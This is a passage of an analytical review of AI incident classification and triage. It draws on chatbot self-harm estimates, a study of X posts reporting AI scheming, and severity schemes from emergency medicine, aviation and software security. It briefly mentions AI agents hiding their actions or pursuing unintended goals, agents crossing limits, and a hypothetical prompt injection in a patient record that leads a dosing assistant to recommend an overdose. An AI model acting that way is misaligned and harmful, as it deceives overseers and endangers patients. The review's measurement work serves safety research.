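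Mengesha and colleagues' main case study, on chatbots and self-harm, covers conversations in which users in the United States sought support. The AI Incident Database had only two matches for 2024, too few to infer a trend because the method requires at least three in each period. The researchers therefore based their estimates mostly on figures that OpenAI had published.

OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this share to their estimate of all American chatbot users, and got about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. From OpenAI's test results, they estimated that its default model gave an undesirable response about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Using these rates, they estimated about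 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per conversation fell to a little over half its earlier level. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as "mitigating", with medium confidence. Their simulation, which uses rough uncertainty estimates, gives this category a weight of 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

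However, the estimate of harm depends on the estimate of exposure. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of responses that were undesirable in OpenAI's tests, so dividing harm by exposure only returns that share, which was 60% in 2024 and about 33% in 2025. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore rests on OpenAI's assessment of its own models, which Mengesha and colleagues applied to every other company's. The finding may be right, but the number of users, which took the most work to estimate, has little influence on it. OpenAI's tests also used especially difficult conversations, so the totals could be much too high.

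The label "mitigating" is also easy to misread. The rate of harmful conversations fell, but by these estimates there were 1.6 million more of them in 2025 than in 2024. A company comparing two versions of a chatbot might reasonably use the rate, but a crisis service deciding how many people to hire needs the total.

The evidence on driverless cars is stronger. American crash reports that met the study's criteria rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven rose faster, from 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.5. The researchers had to estimate the distance for 2025, partly from two different figures for the share driven by Waymo, the largest operator. If they had used only the figure that gives the lower distance, the rate would still have fallen, to about 7.5.

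### Controlling for attention

Researchers who cannot measure exposure can at least check whether people are simply talking more about a problem. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for cases in which AI systems appeared to pursue goals their users had not intended, or to hide what they were doing. They collected about 3.4 million posts from the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026, and a language model narrowed these to 183,420 possible reports. A stronger model scored each report from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. After removing duplicates, they counted 698 incidents with a score of at least 5.

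Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, possible reports rose by a factor of 1.7, and posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose by a factor of 1.3. The number of incidents per possible report therefore nearly tripled. If people had only been posting more about the subject, that ratio should have stayed about the same.

False positives could account for many of the incidents but probably not for the growth. Only 895 reports, about 0.5%, scored 5 or more before the researchers removed duplicates. If the model wrongly gave such a score to one report in 500, about 40% of the 895 would be mistakes. The researchers tested the model on 52 posts, far too few to rule out that error rate. But if the error rate was constant, the mistakes grew only as fast as the number of posts, by a factor of 1.7, and real incidents grew more than 4.9-fold. Errors could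 explain the rise only if the error rate increased, for instance because users began to post more ambiguous screenshots of AI agents at work.

The comparison with posts controls for attention but not for how much people used agents. Several developers released new agents during these months, so people may have given agents many more tasks in which something could go wrong. Users may also have become better at documenting what they saw. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge these explanations and say that they would need the total number of interactions to measure how readily models behave this way. Their result is good evidence that credible reports increased faster than general discussion, but it doesn't show that any given model became more likely to scheme.

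### Why severity levels can't be averaged

Averaging severity levels can mislead researchers about whether incidents are getting worse, because the scale ranks the levels without specifying how much worse each one is than the last. Suppose that in one year eight incidents are at level 1 and two are at level 5, and in the next year all ten are at level 2. The average level rises from 1.8 to 2.0, so the second year looks worse. But if each level is ten times as bad as the one below, the levels are worth 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and the average falls from about 2,001 to 10.

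In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) tried to avoid assuming equal distances between severity levels when they analysed 1,498 incidents from MIT's tracker. One of their measures is the area under a curve that plots the cumulative share of incidents against the rank of each severity level. Because the ranks are evenly spaced, this area is only the average level on a different scale, so it still assumes equal distances. Malicious content has the most severe direct harms on this measure. Their other main measures capture how unevenly incidents are spread across the levels, and on these, environmental harm comes first and malicious content last. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value on these measures does not mean greater severity.

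A simpler approach is to publish the share of incidents at or above each level. If one year's share is higher at some levels and lower at none, its incidents were worse on the whole, however far apart the levels are. In the example, the first year has more incidents at level 5 and the second has more at level 2 or above, so the comparison depends on how much worse level 5 is. A triage team has to make that judgement when it sets M, the cost of a miss. Researchers can leave it to their readers by publishing the counts for every level.

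## What have medicine, aviation and computer security learned from classifying incidents?

Hospitals, aviation authorities and computer security teams weighed the risk of missing emergencies against the risk of raising needless alarms long before anyone reported an AI incident. All three fields use separate labels for deciding what to do next and for compiling statistics. Researchers have tested some of these labels with hundreds of assessors and on millions of cases.

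### Sorting patients on arrival

A nurse in an emergency department has a few minutes to decide which patients can wait. More than 70% of American departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from level 1 for the most urgent patients to level 5 for the least. Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, describe the four questions that a nurse works through:

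1. Does the patient need a life-saving intervention now? If so, the level is 1.
2. Is it unsafe for the patient to wait? If so, the level is 2.
3. How many kinds of resource, such as laboratory tests, X-rays or intravenous drugs, will the patient need? None means level 5 and one means level 4.
4. If the patient needs two or more, are the vital signs normal? If they are, the level is 3. If not, the nurse considers level 2.

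The first two questions are about danger, but the third is about workload. Tablets and splints don't count as resources, so a patient who needs only those is at level 5, while one who needs a blood test and a scan is at level 3, even if both turn out to have something minor. The number of level 3 patients therefore reflects a hospital's workload more than it reflects illness. Hospitals code diagnoses to get statistics on illness.

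Jordi and colleagues gave 69 trained nurses at four Swiss hospitals 30 written cases from the handbook of the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a triage scale on which level 1 is the most urgent. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, was 0.78, just under the conventional 0.80 for firm conclusions. But only 59.6% of the ratings matched the handbook's answers, and 26.8% were not urgent enough. For level 1 cases, 42.8% were right. Even so, 78% of the nurses felt confident about their answers. Agreement was high partly because the nurses made the same mistakes. For example, only one of the 69 gave the handbook's answer for a feverish, breathless patient with chronic lung disease. Alpha also gives partial credit for choosing a neighbouring level. The written format may explain some of the errors, since a nurse reading a case can't see the patient struggling to breathe.

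Nurses at the two larger hospitals, which held regular refresher training, got 54% and 52% of the level 1 ratings right, compared with 14% and 35% at the smaller hospitals. But they did worse on level 5 cases, which they more often rated too urgent, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four hospitals. Training might explain the better level 1 results, but these nurses may simply have been more inclined to rate any case as urgent. Anyone comparing two AI response teams should therefore check how often each rates incidents too urgent as well as not urgent enough.

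Seniority doesn't guarantee agreement. *Emergency Severity index* (Mirhaghi et al., 2015) reports agreement (kappa) of 0.54 among nurses and 0.45 among physicians, but 0.81 among experts.

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared the ESI levels assigned in 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian emergency departments with what happened to the patients afterwards. Eight doctors and nurses first wrote rules for detecting wrong levels from electronic records. For example, a level 3 patient was undertriaged (rated not urgent enough) if they later needed a listed critical drug or procedure, and overtriaged if they used fewer than two kinds of resource. Reviewers then judged 200 records without seeing the rules' results, and agreed with those results 96% of the time.

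By these rules, nurses overtriaged 28.9% of patients and undertriaged 3.3%. We would expect roughly this pattern from staff who consider a miss much worse than a false alarm. The undertriage rate is low partly because most people who visit an emergency department are not critically ill. Among those who were, the nurses missed about a third. Some of these misses may have been reasonable at the time, because the comparison assumes that the nurse knew exactly what each patient would need.

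Error rates also differed by race. The study's counts imply that nurses undertriaged about 4.0% of visits by Black patients and 3.1% of those by non-Hispanic white patients, and overtriaged 34.6% and 26.0%, respectively. These raw figures don't adjust for age or illness, but they suggest that triage levels could mislead researchers who use them to compare how ill two groups were.

*Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025) pooled 27 studies with 510,777 patients. Nurses had given an urgent rating to about 82% of the patients who died soon afterwards and to about the same share of those who went to intensive care. The share for deaths ranged from 46% to 100% in individual studies.

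The pooled results also show how many false alarms to expect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are critically ill. With the sensitivity of 81.5% and specificity of 81.7% that Wandl and colleagues calculated for intensive care, nurses would rate about 246 patients urgent. About 82 of these would be critically ill, and the other 18 or so critically ill patients would be left waiting. Wandl and colleagues consider this good enough for a first sorting by busy staff, but unacceptable if nobody properly examines the remaining patients afterwards.

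### "Serious" and "severe" drug reactions

Drug regulators distinguish between serious and severe reactions. A reaction is *serious* if it kills the patient, threatens their life, leads to a hospital admission or a longer stay, or causes lasting disability or a birth defect. Doctors use *severe* to describe how intense a reaction is. A severe headache that passes by evening is usually not serious, but a moderate rash is serious if it keeps someone in hospital overnight. Seriousness helps determine whether a company has to send the regulator an urgent report.

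In the hypothetical hospital, the bleeding patient's injury is only level 3 of 5 for severity, but it would count as serious under the drug rules if it prolonged his stay. A clerk could check whether it did from the admission and discharge dates. The EU's AI Act instead refers to "serious harm" to health, so a company first has to decide how much harm counts as serious.

Hospital admission is an imperfect sign that a drug reaction is serious, because a cautious doctor may admit a patient whom another would send home. A country with plenty of hospital beds could also classify more reactions to the same drug as serious. But the rule is useful as a trigger because the people who use it rarely have to guess whether it applies.

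### From patient records to statistics

Hospitals also use different vocabularies for care and for statistics. Clinicians can record findings in SNOMED CT, a detailed terminology, while health statistics mostly use the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which has far fewer categories. A doctor treating a bleeding ulcer needs to know that a blood thinner contributed to it, whereas a statistician may only need to count the ulcer. Vikström, Skånér and colleagues note in *Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10* (2007) that the two kinds of system differ in structure as well as purpose.

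In principle, a hospital could record each case once in detail and let software derive the statistics, but the translation loses a lot. *Mapping of UK Biobank clinical codes* compares three ways of converting Read codes, an older British system for medical records, into ICD-10:

| Route from Read codes to ICD-10 | Share of poor results |
|---|---|
| Direct, mapped by hand | 31% imprecise or incorrect |
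| Through SNOMED CT codes that people had curated | 48.2% imprecise or missing |
| Through SNOMED CT, fully automatic | 65.9% imprecise or missing |

Adding an intermediate vocabulary made the results worse, even when people had curated it. With automatic mapping, 43.4% of terms received no ICD-10 code. Translating one AI taxonomy into another through a third is likely to cause similar losses.

In Alberta, software converts the problem lists that clinicians keep for their patients into ICD-10 codes. Sandhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing terminology mappings to ICD-10 coded data in Discharge Abstract Database*, compared these codes with those in the province's hospital discharge database for 498,834 records. The two sets of codes agreed only 43.4% of the time, even at the level of broad three-digit categories. Faulty conversion is probably only part of the reason. Clinicians keep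 problem lists to help care for patients, so the lists may omit conditions that matter for statistics or include ones unrelated to the hospital stay.

Translation works better when people check it term by term. *Developing a SNOMED CT–Based Value Set to Document Symptoms and Diagnoses* (2025) covers 827 terms for harmful drug events. Software found exact equivalents for 63.1% of them, and two human mappers found them for 91.1% and 85.0%. Agreement between the mappers (kappa) was 0.87, and after discussing 139 disagreements they had a match for 95.3% of the terms. The list was small and specialised, and the target vocabulary was so detailed that the mappers seldom had to put a term in too broad a category.

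*Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding* (2025) found that both people and software did worse at coding diagnoses from hospital letters when a description mixed several findings. People came closer than software to the reference codes, although clinicians found the software's codes acceptable about 90% of the time. An AI incident report that describes a privacy breach, a financial loss and a cover-up in one paragraph is probably hard to code for the same reason, and splitting it into separate findings first would help.

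### Investigating crashes and near-crashes

International aviation rules define an accident as an event in the operation of an aircraft that kills or seriously injures someone, badly damages the aircraft, or leaves it missing. A serious incident is one in which an accident was highly likely. Both normally lead to an official investigation. For statistics, analysts sort events into occurrence categories, such as running off a runway or losing control in flight. A mid-air collision and a near-collision belong to the same category, so analysts can study them together despite their different outcomes.

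Under the aviation rule, the overdose that the pharmacist stopped at the invented hospital would probably count as a serious incident, because only one person's attention prevented an injury.

Investigators also need to classify causes. *Development of effective human factors interventions for aviation safety management* describes the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which has 18 categories on four levels. The analyst starts with active failures, the errors or violations closest to the event, then works up to latent conditions, weaknesses that were already present, such as poor supervision or decisions by senior management. With enough cases, researchers can test statistically which latent conditions tend to accompany which errors.

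Under HFACS, the invented hospital's lack of a night pharmacist would be a latent condition, and the active failure would be a nurse giving ten times the right dose without questioning it. Using a companion framework, the analyst then considers five kinds of remedy for each failure: organisational, human, technical, changes to the task and changes to the surroundings. The hospital could hire a night pharmacist, program the assistant to block extreme doses, or have a second nurse check every blood thinner. The analyst compares these options by cost, feasibility, acceptability, likely effectiveness and durability.

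Filling in the upper levels requires rosters, training records and interviews. An official investigator can demand these, but a volunteer who codes a newspaper article usually can't get them. An AI database that adopted all four levels would probably have many well-documented errors at the lowest level and "unknown" in almost every field above it.

### Scoring software flaws

Security teams learn of more software flaws than they can fix at once. A flaw is a hazard because it could lead to a break-in, though it may never do so. Public databases give each one an identifying number, a label for its type, and usually a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). To produce the score, an assessor answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker needs an account, and a formula combines the answers. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and those from 9.0 as critical.

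The type label is mainly for statistics and the score for decisions, but the two uses overlap. An annual list of the 25 most dangerous types of weakness combines how common each type is with how severe its flaws are, so inconsistent scores also affect the statistics. FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, warns that the score measures severity, not risk. Yet 59% of the users surveyed in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) use it to decide what to fix first.

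Wunder and colleagues had 196 CVSS users score four flaws each, concentrating on questions that experts had called difficult. One flaw lets an attacker hide code in a web page and run it in every visitor's browser. The official answer to whether this attack requires action by a user is yes, because the victim has to open the page, but only 58% of assessors chose it. On a second question, whether the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component, they split roughly 60 to 40 for every flaw tested. With such a split, two assessors picked at random would agree about 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 50% if both had answered by tossing a coin.

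These disagreements can change what a team does. Suppose a flaw of this kind is easy to exploit over the internet without an account, and has a limited effect on the secrecy and integrity of data. The CVSS formula gives four possible scores:

| | Damage stays in the component | Damage can spread |
|---|---|---|
| A user has to act | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| No user has to act | 6.5 | 7.2 |

Three of the scores are medium and one is high. If a company fixes all high-rated flaws within a week, its deadline for this flaw depends on two questions that professionals answer almost at random.

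Participants were also inconsistent with their own earlier ratings. Nine months later, 59 of them each rescored two of their original flaws from the same descriptions, and 68% put at least one in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) had changed.

Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. Assessors who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, as did those who could correctly answer questions about the rules. About 30% had never read the documents. Personal factors together explained only about 12% of the variation in accuracy, so Wunder and colleagues blame the scoring questions and the scattered guidance more than the assessors. One participant admitted choosing an answer he thought arbitrary because it produced the low score he wanted. Any scheme that shows assessors the result as they work carries this risk.

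FIRST released a new version of CVSS in late 2023. It drops the question about spreading damage and distinguishes attacks that only need a user to open a page from those in which the attacker has to persuade the user. These changes address two of the weakest points the study found, but a new test is needed to show whether assessors now agree more.

### Replacing the score with an action

Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019), in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, proposed an alternative called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). The analyst works through a decision tree, answering questions such as whether attackers already exploit the flaw and what it could do to people's safety. Each branch ends in a recommendation, such as fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, sooner, or immediately. Companies that write software and companies that use it have separate trees.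 CISA developed its own tree in 2020 for government bodies and critical infrastructure, according to its *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*.

SSVC's decision trees can rank flaws in the opposite order to CVSS. *Evaluation of the Draft Trees*, from CERT/CC, the security centre at Carnegie Mellon University where SSVC began, describes a flaw in an insulin pump that could let an attacker trigger a dose. That flaw scored 5.3 on CVSS, while a flaw in financial software that nobody was known to have exploited scored 8.8. SSVC recommended fixing the pump ahead of schedule and leaving the financial software for the next routine update. Most people would probably prefer that order, and the tree makes the reasons for it easy to trace.

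It is less clear that different analysts would reach the same recommendation. CERT/CC asked six analysts to assess nine flaws from the viewpoint of both supplier and user. All six worked from identical information sheets, and five of them had written the system. CERT/CC measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several coders that ignores the order of the categories:

| Question or result | Fleiss' kappa |
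|---|---|
| Has anyone exploited the flaw? | 0.81 |
| How much control would an attacker gain? | 0.68 |
| How exposed is the system? | 0.48 |
| How badly could it affect the organisation's work? | 0.15 |
| How badly could it affect safety? | 0.12 |
| Recommendation for the supplier | 0.23 |
| Recommendation for the user | 0.30 |

The analysts agreed well about what attackers had already done but poorly about how bad the consequences could be. CERT/CC measured agreement after the analysts had met to discuss their differences and could change their answers, so their first answers may have agreed even less. For at least one flaw, the recommendations for the user were two steps apart on the four-step scale that determines how fast someone acts. CERT/CC then made about ten changes, including removing one question, but did not repeat the test.

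These results show that vague questions remain a problem even when a scheme ends by recommending an action. The two studies used different security flaws, questions and statistics, so they don't show that SSVC is less reliable than CVSS. An SSVC recommendation is also a poor basis for comparing organisations, because it depends partly on the user's circumstances.

CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* suggests a way to limit this problem. Each organisation may redraw its decision tree, but it should keep the standard questions, definitions and possible answers. Two hospitals could then agree that attackers are exploiting a flaw and still respond differently, because only one can take the affected machine offline. Researchers could compare the answers and ignore the trees' recommendations.

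### What carries over to AI

The easiest lesson to adopt is to ask responders first about things that have already happened. In the SSVC pilot, analysts agreed far more about exploitation than about possible harm. A team handling an AI incident would probably find it easier to say whether the agent entered an outside system than to estimate how bad the incident could get. The team still needs that estimate, because waiting for harm defeats the purpose of triage, but it could base the first response on a few observable facts and leave the estimate to someone with more time.

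AI developers could also check their triage as Sax and colleagues did, by writing rules for what counts as a wrong decision and applying them to past cases. This would work well for an agent that crossed a limit during a test, because the developer's own logs contain the evidence. It would work less well for harm to the public. Hospital records show which patients later needed intensive care, but a company that dismisses a complaint about its chatbot may never learn what happened to the user.

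Measuring exposure is a similar problem. The Californian hospitals recorded every visit, including millions of harmless ones, so Sax and colleagues could calculate rates. A developer can count its own test runs just as easily, but outsiders who rely on press reports usually have no such count.

Aviation's treatment of near misses depends on law as much as on classification, because the law doesn't let airlines decide whether a near-collision deserves an investigation. The US agencies' "control near-miss" gives AI developers a comparable category, but reporting one is voluntary, so a low count could mean that systems are safe or that companies aren't reporting. Legislators could copy the aviation rule fairly directly for loss of control. The rule would be harder to apply to a chatbot that gives millions of people slightly bad advice, because no single conversation comes close to a disaster.

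Triage nurses also assess something that changes more slowly than AI. The signs that a patient can't breathe are the same as when the ESI appeared in 1998, whereas an AI agent may get new tools and permissions in a month. Computer security is a closer comparison, and FIRST had to replace questions that had stopped working or had never worked. The HFACS categories may last longer than most because they describe how people and organisations fail, and a hospital can be short of staff whichever AI model it uses.

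Training still leaves many errors. The Swiss nurses had three or four hours of instruction in the ESI and used it in their daily work, yet they got four in ten written cases wrong. Many AI incident coders are volunteers or language models, and even experts have little shared practice. Putting the rule and a worked example beside each question on the form would take little work, and the CVSS results suggest it would help more than recruiting people with longer careers.

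Hospitals can tolerate triage errors partly because a nurse or doctor will see the patient again. If a patient is wrongly sent to the waiting room, staff may see him collapse, but nobody will notice that an AI report was wrongly discarded if its file stays closed. A team that uses a triage scale from medicine therefore also needs to recheck its decisions, for example by reopening a random sample of discarded cases every week.

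## Should triage and research share one taxonomy?

An organisation that both responds to AI incidents and studies them can arrange its labels in three ways. With a single taxonomy, responders and researchers use the same categories. With a split taxonomy, each group has its own categories, and someone translates between them or codes each case twice. With a shared core, staff record one set of facts, and written rules turn those facts into a triage label and a research label.

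### From report to label

A single taxonomy takes the least work because nobody reads a case twice. But the safety officer at the hypothetical hospital would have had to choose a category such as "malfunction, physical harm, level 3" at eleven at night, before she knew the cause or whether the patient would recover, and that category would have stayed in the database.

With a split taxonomy, she labels the case "red" and switches off the assistant. After the team closes the case, a second coder can read the file and choose a research label from scratch. Alternatively, software can assign the label using a crosswalk, a table that translates one taxonomy's categories into another's. This takes seconds but works only if the triage categories describe the case. "Red" doesn't identify a cause or a type of harm, so the hospital would also need descriptive triage categories such as "wrong dose given"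 and "wrong dose stopped".

With a shared core, the officer answers three factual questions: did the patient receive the dose, is the assistant still running, and can anyone check doses by hand tonight? The hospital's rule makes the case red if a patient received a wrong dose, the assistant is still running and nobody can check its suggestions. Months later, researchers apply their own rule to the first answer and the facts that investigators added. A larger hospital with a night pharmacist would rate the same event amber, but the researchers could see from the third answer that only the staffing differed. Security teams that use SSVC work in much the same way when they share standard questions and adapt the decision tree.

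### What a crosswalk loses

The words "incident" and "hazard" already cause trouble for anyone who translates between AI taxonomies. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, propose a list of components for mandatory incident reports. They adopt the OECD's definition of an incident but separate near misses from hazards, which the OECD groups together. The AI Incident Database groups near misses with incidents instead, and records flaws that have not yet caused an event as "issues". Three cases at the invented hospital would therefore get these labels:

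| Case | AI Incident Database | OECD | Dixon and Frase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient receives the overdose and bleeds | Incident | Incident | Incident |
| The pharmacist stops the overdose | Incident | Hazard | Near miss |
| A technician finds the flaw before it affects anyone | Issue | Hazard | Hazard |

Dixon and Frase's labels can be converted into either of the other two sets without error, because each of their categories fits inside a single category in each set. Labels from the other sets can't be reliably converted back. For example, the OECD's "hazard" covers both the pharmacist stopping a real overdose and the technician finding a flaw, so the label alone doesn't show which happened. Paeth and colleagues planned to harmonise the database's "issues" with the OECD's "hazards", but renaming one as the other would still leave near misses classified differently in the two systems.

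A crosswalk also can't supply information that nobody collected. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists 26 fields that an incident record should contain, excluding details about the submitter. By its count, the AI Incident Database had 7 of these and the AIAAIC repository had 18, but only 5 appeared in both. Neither had fields for severity, cause or software version. The comparison covers only the basic fields, so the gap is smaller for incidents that also have labels from CSET or another hosted taxonomy.

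Even a complete crosswalk adds its own mistakes to those of the triage team. Suppose 85% of triage labels are correct and the crosswalk translates correctly in 90% of cases. If the errors are independent and never cancel, the share of correct research labels is:

0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5%

Of 1,000 cases, 765 would have the right research label, 150 would have the wrong one because the triage label was wrong, and 85 would have the wrong one because the crosswalk mistranslated a correct triage label. This assumes that the two kinds of error are independent and that a bad translation never turns a wrong triage label into the right research label. Without independence, the share of correct research labels could range from 75%, if the errors never fall on the same case, to 85%, if the same awkward cases cause both kinds of error.

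A second coder who reads the files avoids both kinds of error but makes new ones. Recoding 1,000 cases at 20 minutes each takes about 333 hours. If the second coder is right 90% of the time, the hospital gets 135 more correct labels than it would from the crosswalk, and each additional correct label takes about two and a half hours of work.

A language model could do this second coding much faster. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort risks that developers had described into two taxonomies, one from DeepMind and one from MIT. The model classified each risk three times, and the researchers kept the categories it chose at least twice. Its labels agreed with manual ones for 84% of 50 risks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 93%. For the risks in MIT's own repository, it matched MIT's manual labels 83% of the time.

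Those figures are no better than the 85% assumed for the hospital's triage team, even though these two taxonomies were an easy pair because MIT built its version by extending DeepMind's. However, many of the mismatches may not be mistakes. One risk in MIT's repository concerns AI-generated content that spreads false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. MIT filed it under discrimination and the model filed it under misinformation, and both are reasonable. A crosswalk that matches each category to a single other category would have had the same problem.

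Rao and colleagues later reviewed all the labels in their catalogue by hand and judged fewer than 1% wrong. This is probably lower than the 84% agreement would suggest because a reviewer who can see a label will accept any defensible category, while an independent coder has to choose the same one. An organisation that wants to know how well its second coding works should therefore hide the first label from the people who check it.

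### Linking vocabularies by machine

An ontology formally describes concepts and the relations between them in a format that software can process. It can be more precise than a simple crosswalk, for example by recording that a near miss is one kind of OECD hazard instead of treating the two as equivalent. Golpayegani and colleagues built an ontology for describing AI systems and their risks, and a companion vocabulary with hierarchies of more specific terms. They then worked with the maintainers of the Data Privacy Vocabulary to add both to that vocabulary, so that an organisation can use it to describe its duties under privacy law and the AI Act.

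Golpayegani and colleagues had to keep revising their ontologies as EU authorities published seven versions of the AI Act between April 2021 and July 2024. The July 2026 amendments created more uncertainty about which information companies must keep. Most AI risk taxonomies exist only as text in research papers, so someone would have to encode them before software could link them.

Ontologies are most useful to organisations that exchange records often, and much less useful when the facts of a case are unclear. Software can use an ontology to infer that every near miss is a hazard under the OECD's definition, but it can't determine whether a pharmacist stopped a dose or a nurse had already given it.

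### The case for one taxonomy

A single taxonomy avoids all of these translation errors. Staff need only one codebook and one training course, and the people who label a case may have seen evidence that later disappears. It also makes response teams easier to compare. Sidhu and colleagues warn that without standard classes, triage may not be comparable across companies, industries or countries. Participants at the NIST workshop also wanted consistent terms for classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov.

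A taxonomy that serves both triage and research tends to be either too detailed for triage or too coarse for research. Suppose software has just recommended ten times the right dose of a drug. If the triage officer on the night shift has to enter a cause, she will guess, and "malfunction" is the obvious guess. If the taxonomy has only one category for all medication problems that involve AI, she will choose correctly, but a researcher will learn almost nothing from her choice.

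Shared labels also expose research to the incentives of triage. If the label "serious" starts a legal deadline and triggers an inspection, managers have a reason to choose "moderate" in doubtful cases, and researchers who use the same label will see fewer serious incidents. After a scandal, nervous staff can escalate everything, and researchers will see more. These pressures would affect a separate research label less, provided its coder worked from the incident file and had no stake in the response.

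### The case for separate taxonomies

With separate taxonomies, triage staff can use labels that fit the immediate decision, and researchers can wait for the evidence. A second coder also helps catch errors. If the triage team is right 85% of the time and an independent second coder is right 90% of the time, both will be wrong about the same fact in only 1.5% of cases (0.15 × 0.10), so most errors will show up as a disagreement between the two records.

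Those disagreements are also the main drawback. The hospital could blame the assistant in one record and a nurse in another, and a lawyer for the patient would ask which is right. The AI Incident Database accepts several taxonomies partly because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, but that justifies only some disagreements. Two coders can reasonably differ over whether a biased hiring program is mainly a problem of discrimination or of poor testing, since each label answers a different question, but whether the nurse entered the wrong weight is a matter of fact. An organisation whose two records disagree should state whether the disagreement is about interpretation or fact, and settle factual disagreements by checking the evidence.

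The AI Incident Database uses a split design with second coding. This suits research because a new group can work from the same news reports without relying on earlier judgements. But second coding depends on coders having time, and the database's labels have large gaps.

NIST is considering a split based on what went wrong. MeriTalk reports that an update of SP 800-61, NIST's main guide to incident response, may have two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST has not set a deadline for either part.

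*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), the slides in which NIST first proposed the two categories, distinguishes AI "as the object" from AI "as the subject". AI is the object when someone steals a model or poisons its training data, and the subject when it causes the harm, such as when a chatbot encourages a user to harm himself. The split makes sense for response teams because security staff already have procedures for the first category, whereas a company may have nobody in charge of the second. The existing guide was written for cybersecurity incidents, and *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) notes that AI can have roles other than the target, such as making an attacker's phishing messages more convincing.

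The split between attacks on AI systems and harm caused by them is much weaker as a basis for statistics. Suppose an intruder hides an instruction in a patient's record, and the dosing assistant follows it and recommends an overdose. The assistant is both the target of an attack and the cause of an injury. NIST's working definition of the second category excludes harm that results from a compromise of the system's security. The case would therefore count only as a cybersecurity incident, and a researcher who added up the harm in the second category would miss the patient's injury.

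Misuse is also hard to classify. In slides for NIST, McGregor, who helped found the AI Incident Database, argues that it is a security incident when a hosted model fulfils a request it is not supposed to fulfil. If a company added a safeguard against some kind of request, the same user behaviour would then move from "misuse" to "security" whenever the safeguard failed. A researcher might see security incidents rise and misuse fall even though users' behaviour had not changed.

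NIST could keep its two-part guidance and avoid most of this by having responders record separately whether someone compromised the AI system and whether the system's behaviour caused harm. If both answers are yes, the case would go to both teams. Researchers could count each answer regardless of which team handled the case.

### The case for a shared core

Recording facts before assigning labels keeps the triage and research labels consistent, since both come from the same facts. It also lets readers see the reasons for a label. If a hospital corrects the patient's weight in the record, software can update both labels at once, and if researchers later want a different definition of "serious", they can often apply it to the old facts.

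The OECD's common reporting framework is the most international attempt at such a core. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) started with 88 criteria from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. They kept 29, of which 10 appeared in at least three sources and 19 filled gaps. The framework defines the data, and each country decides how to respond. Perset and colleagues argue that countries should agree on a format now because aligning their systems later would be expensive.

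Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, supporting material, information about the submitter, the AI system's link to the incident, the severity and the type of harm. This keeps the form short enough for members of the public but provides too little information for triage. A valid report could omit the date, the country and the name of the system, and no criterion directly records whether the system is still running. Regulators may make more fields mandatory, but if each chooses different ones, only the original seven are sure to be available everywhere.

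Three of those seven are judgements rather than facts. A relative who reports the overdose would have to decide whether the assistant was a "direct cause" or a "contributing factor", or whether the case was "human error". The list doesn't offer "unknown", though she could write it under "other". She would also have to place the case on a scale that runs from hazard and serious hazard to incident, serious incident and disaster. The framework is therefore partly a single taxonomy and requires the same early guesses. Its separate level for serious hazards does at least distinguish a near miss that could have killed fifty people from a trivial flaw.

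Dixon and Frase's components for a US reporting system, published by CSET, are better in this respect. They list seven severity factors, including how many people were exposed, how long the harm lasted and whether anyone can repair it. They don't offer a formula for combining them, so a triage team and a researcher could each apply their own. One factor, "level of severity", is again a judgement, but the others would let a reader check it.

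Dixon and Frase also want companies to submit documents that describe the AI system, the model and the training data. These would help an investigator much more than a triager. Few people could write them during an incident, so a regulator would have to require them in advance or accept them later. Members of the public would fill in a shorter form about the event, the system and the circumstances.

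The length of the form is the biggest practical problem with a shared core. Automated monitors can fill in many technical fields, but Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents. Those people have to find and type each answer. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) suggests linking incident reports to government registers of AI systems, which list each system's purpose, techniques and responsible parties. The hospital's officer could then select the assistant from a list and skip most of the questions about it.

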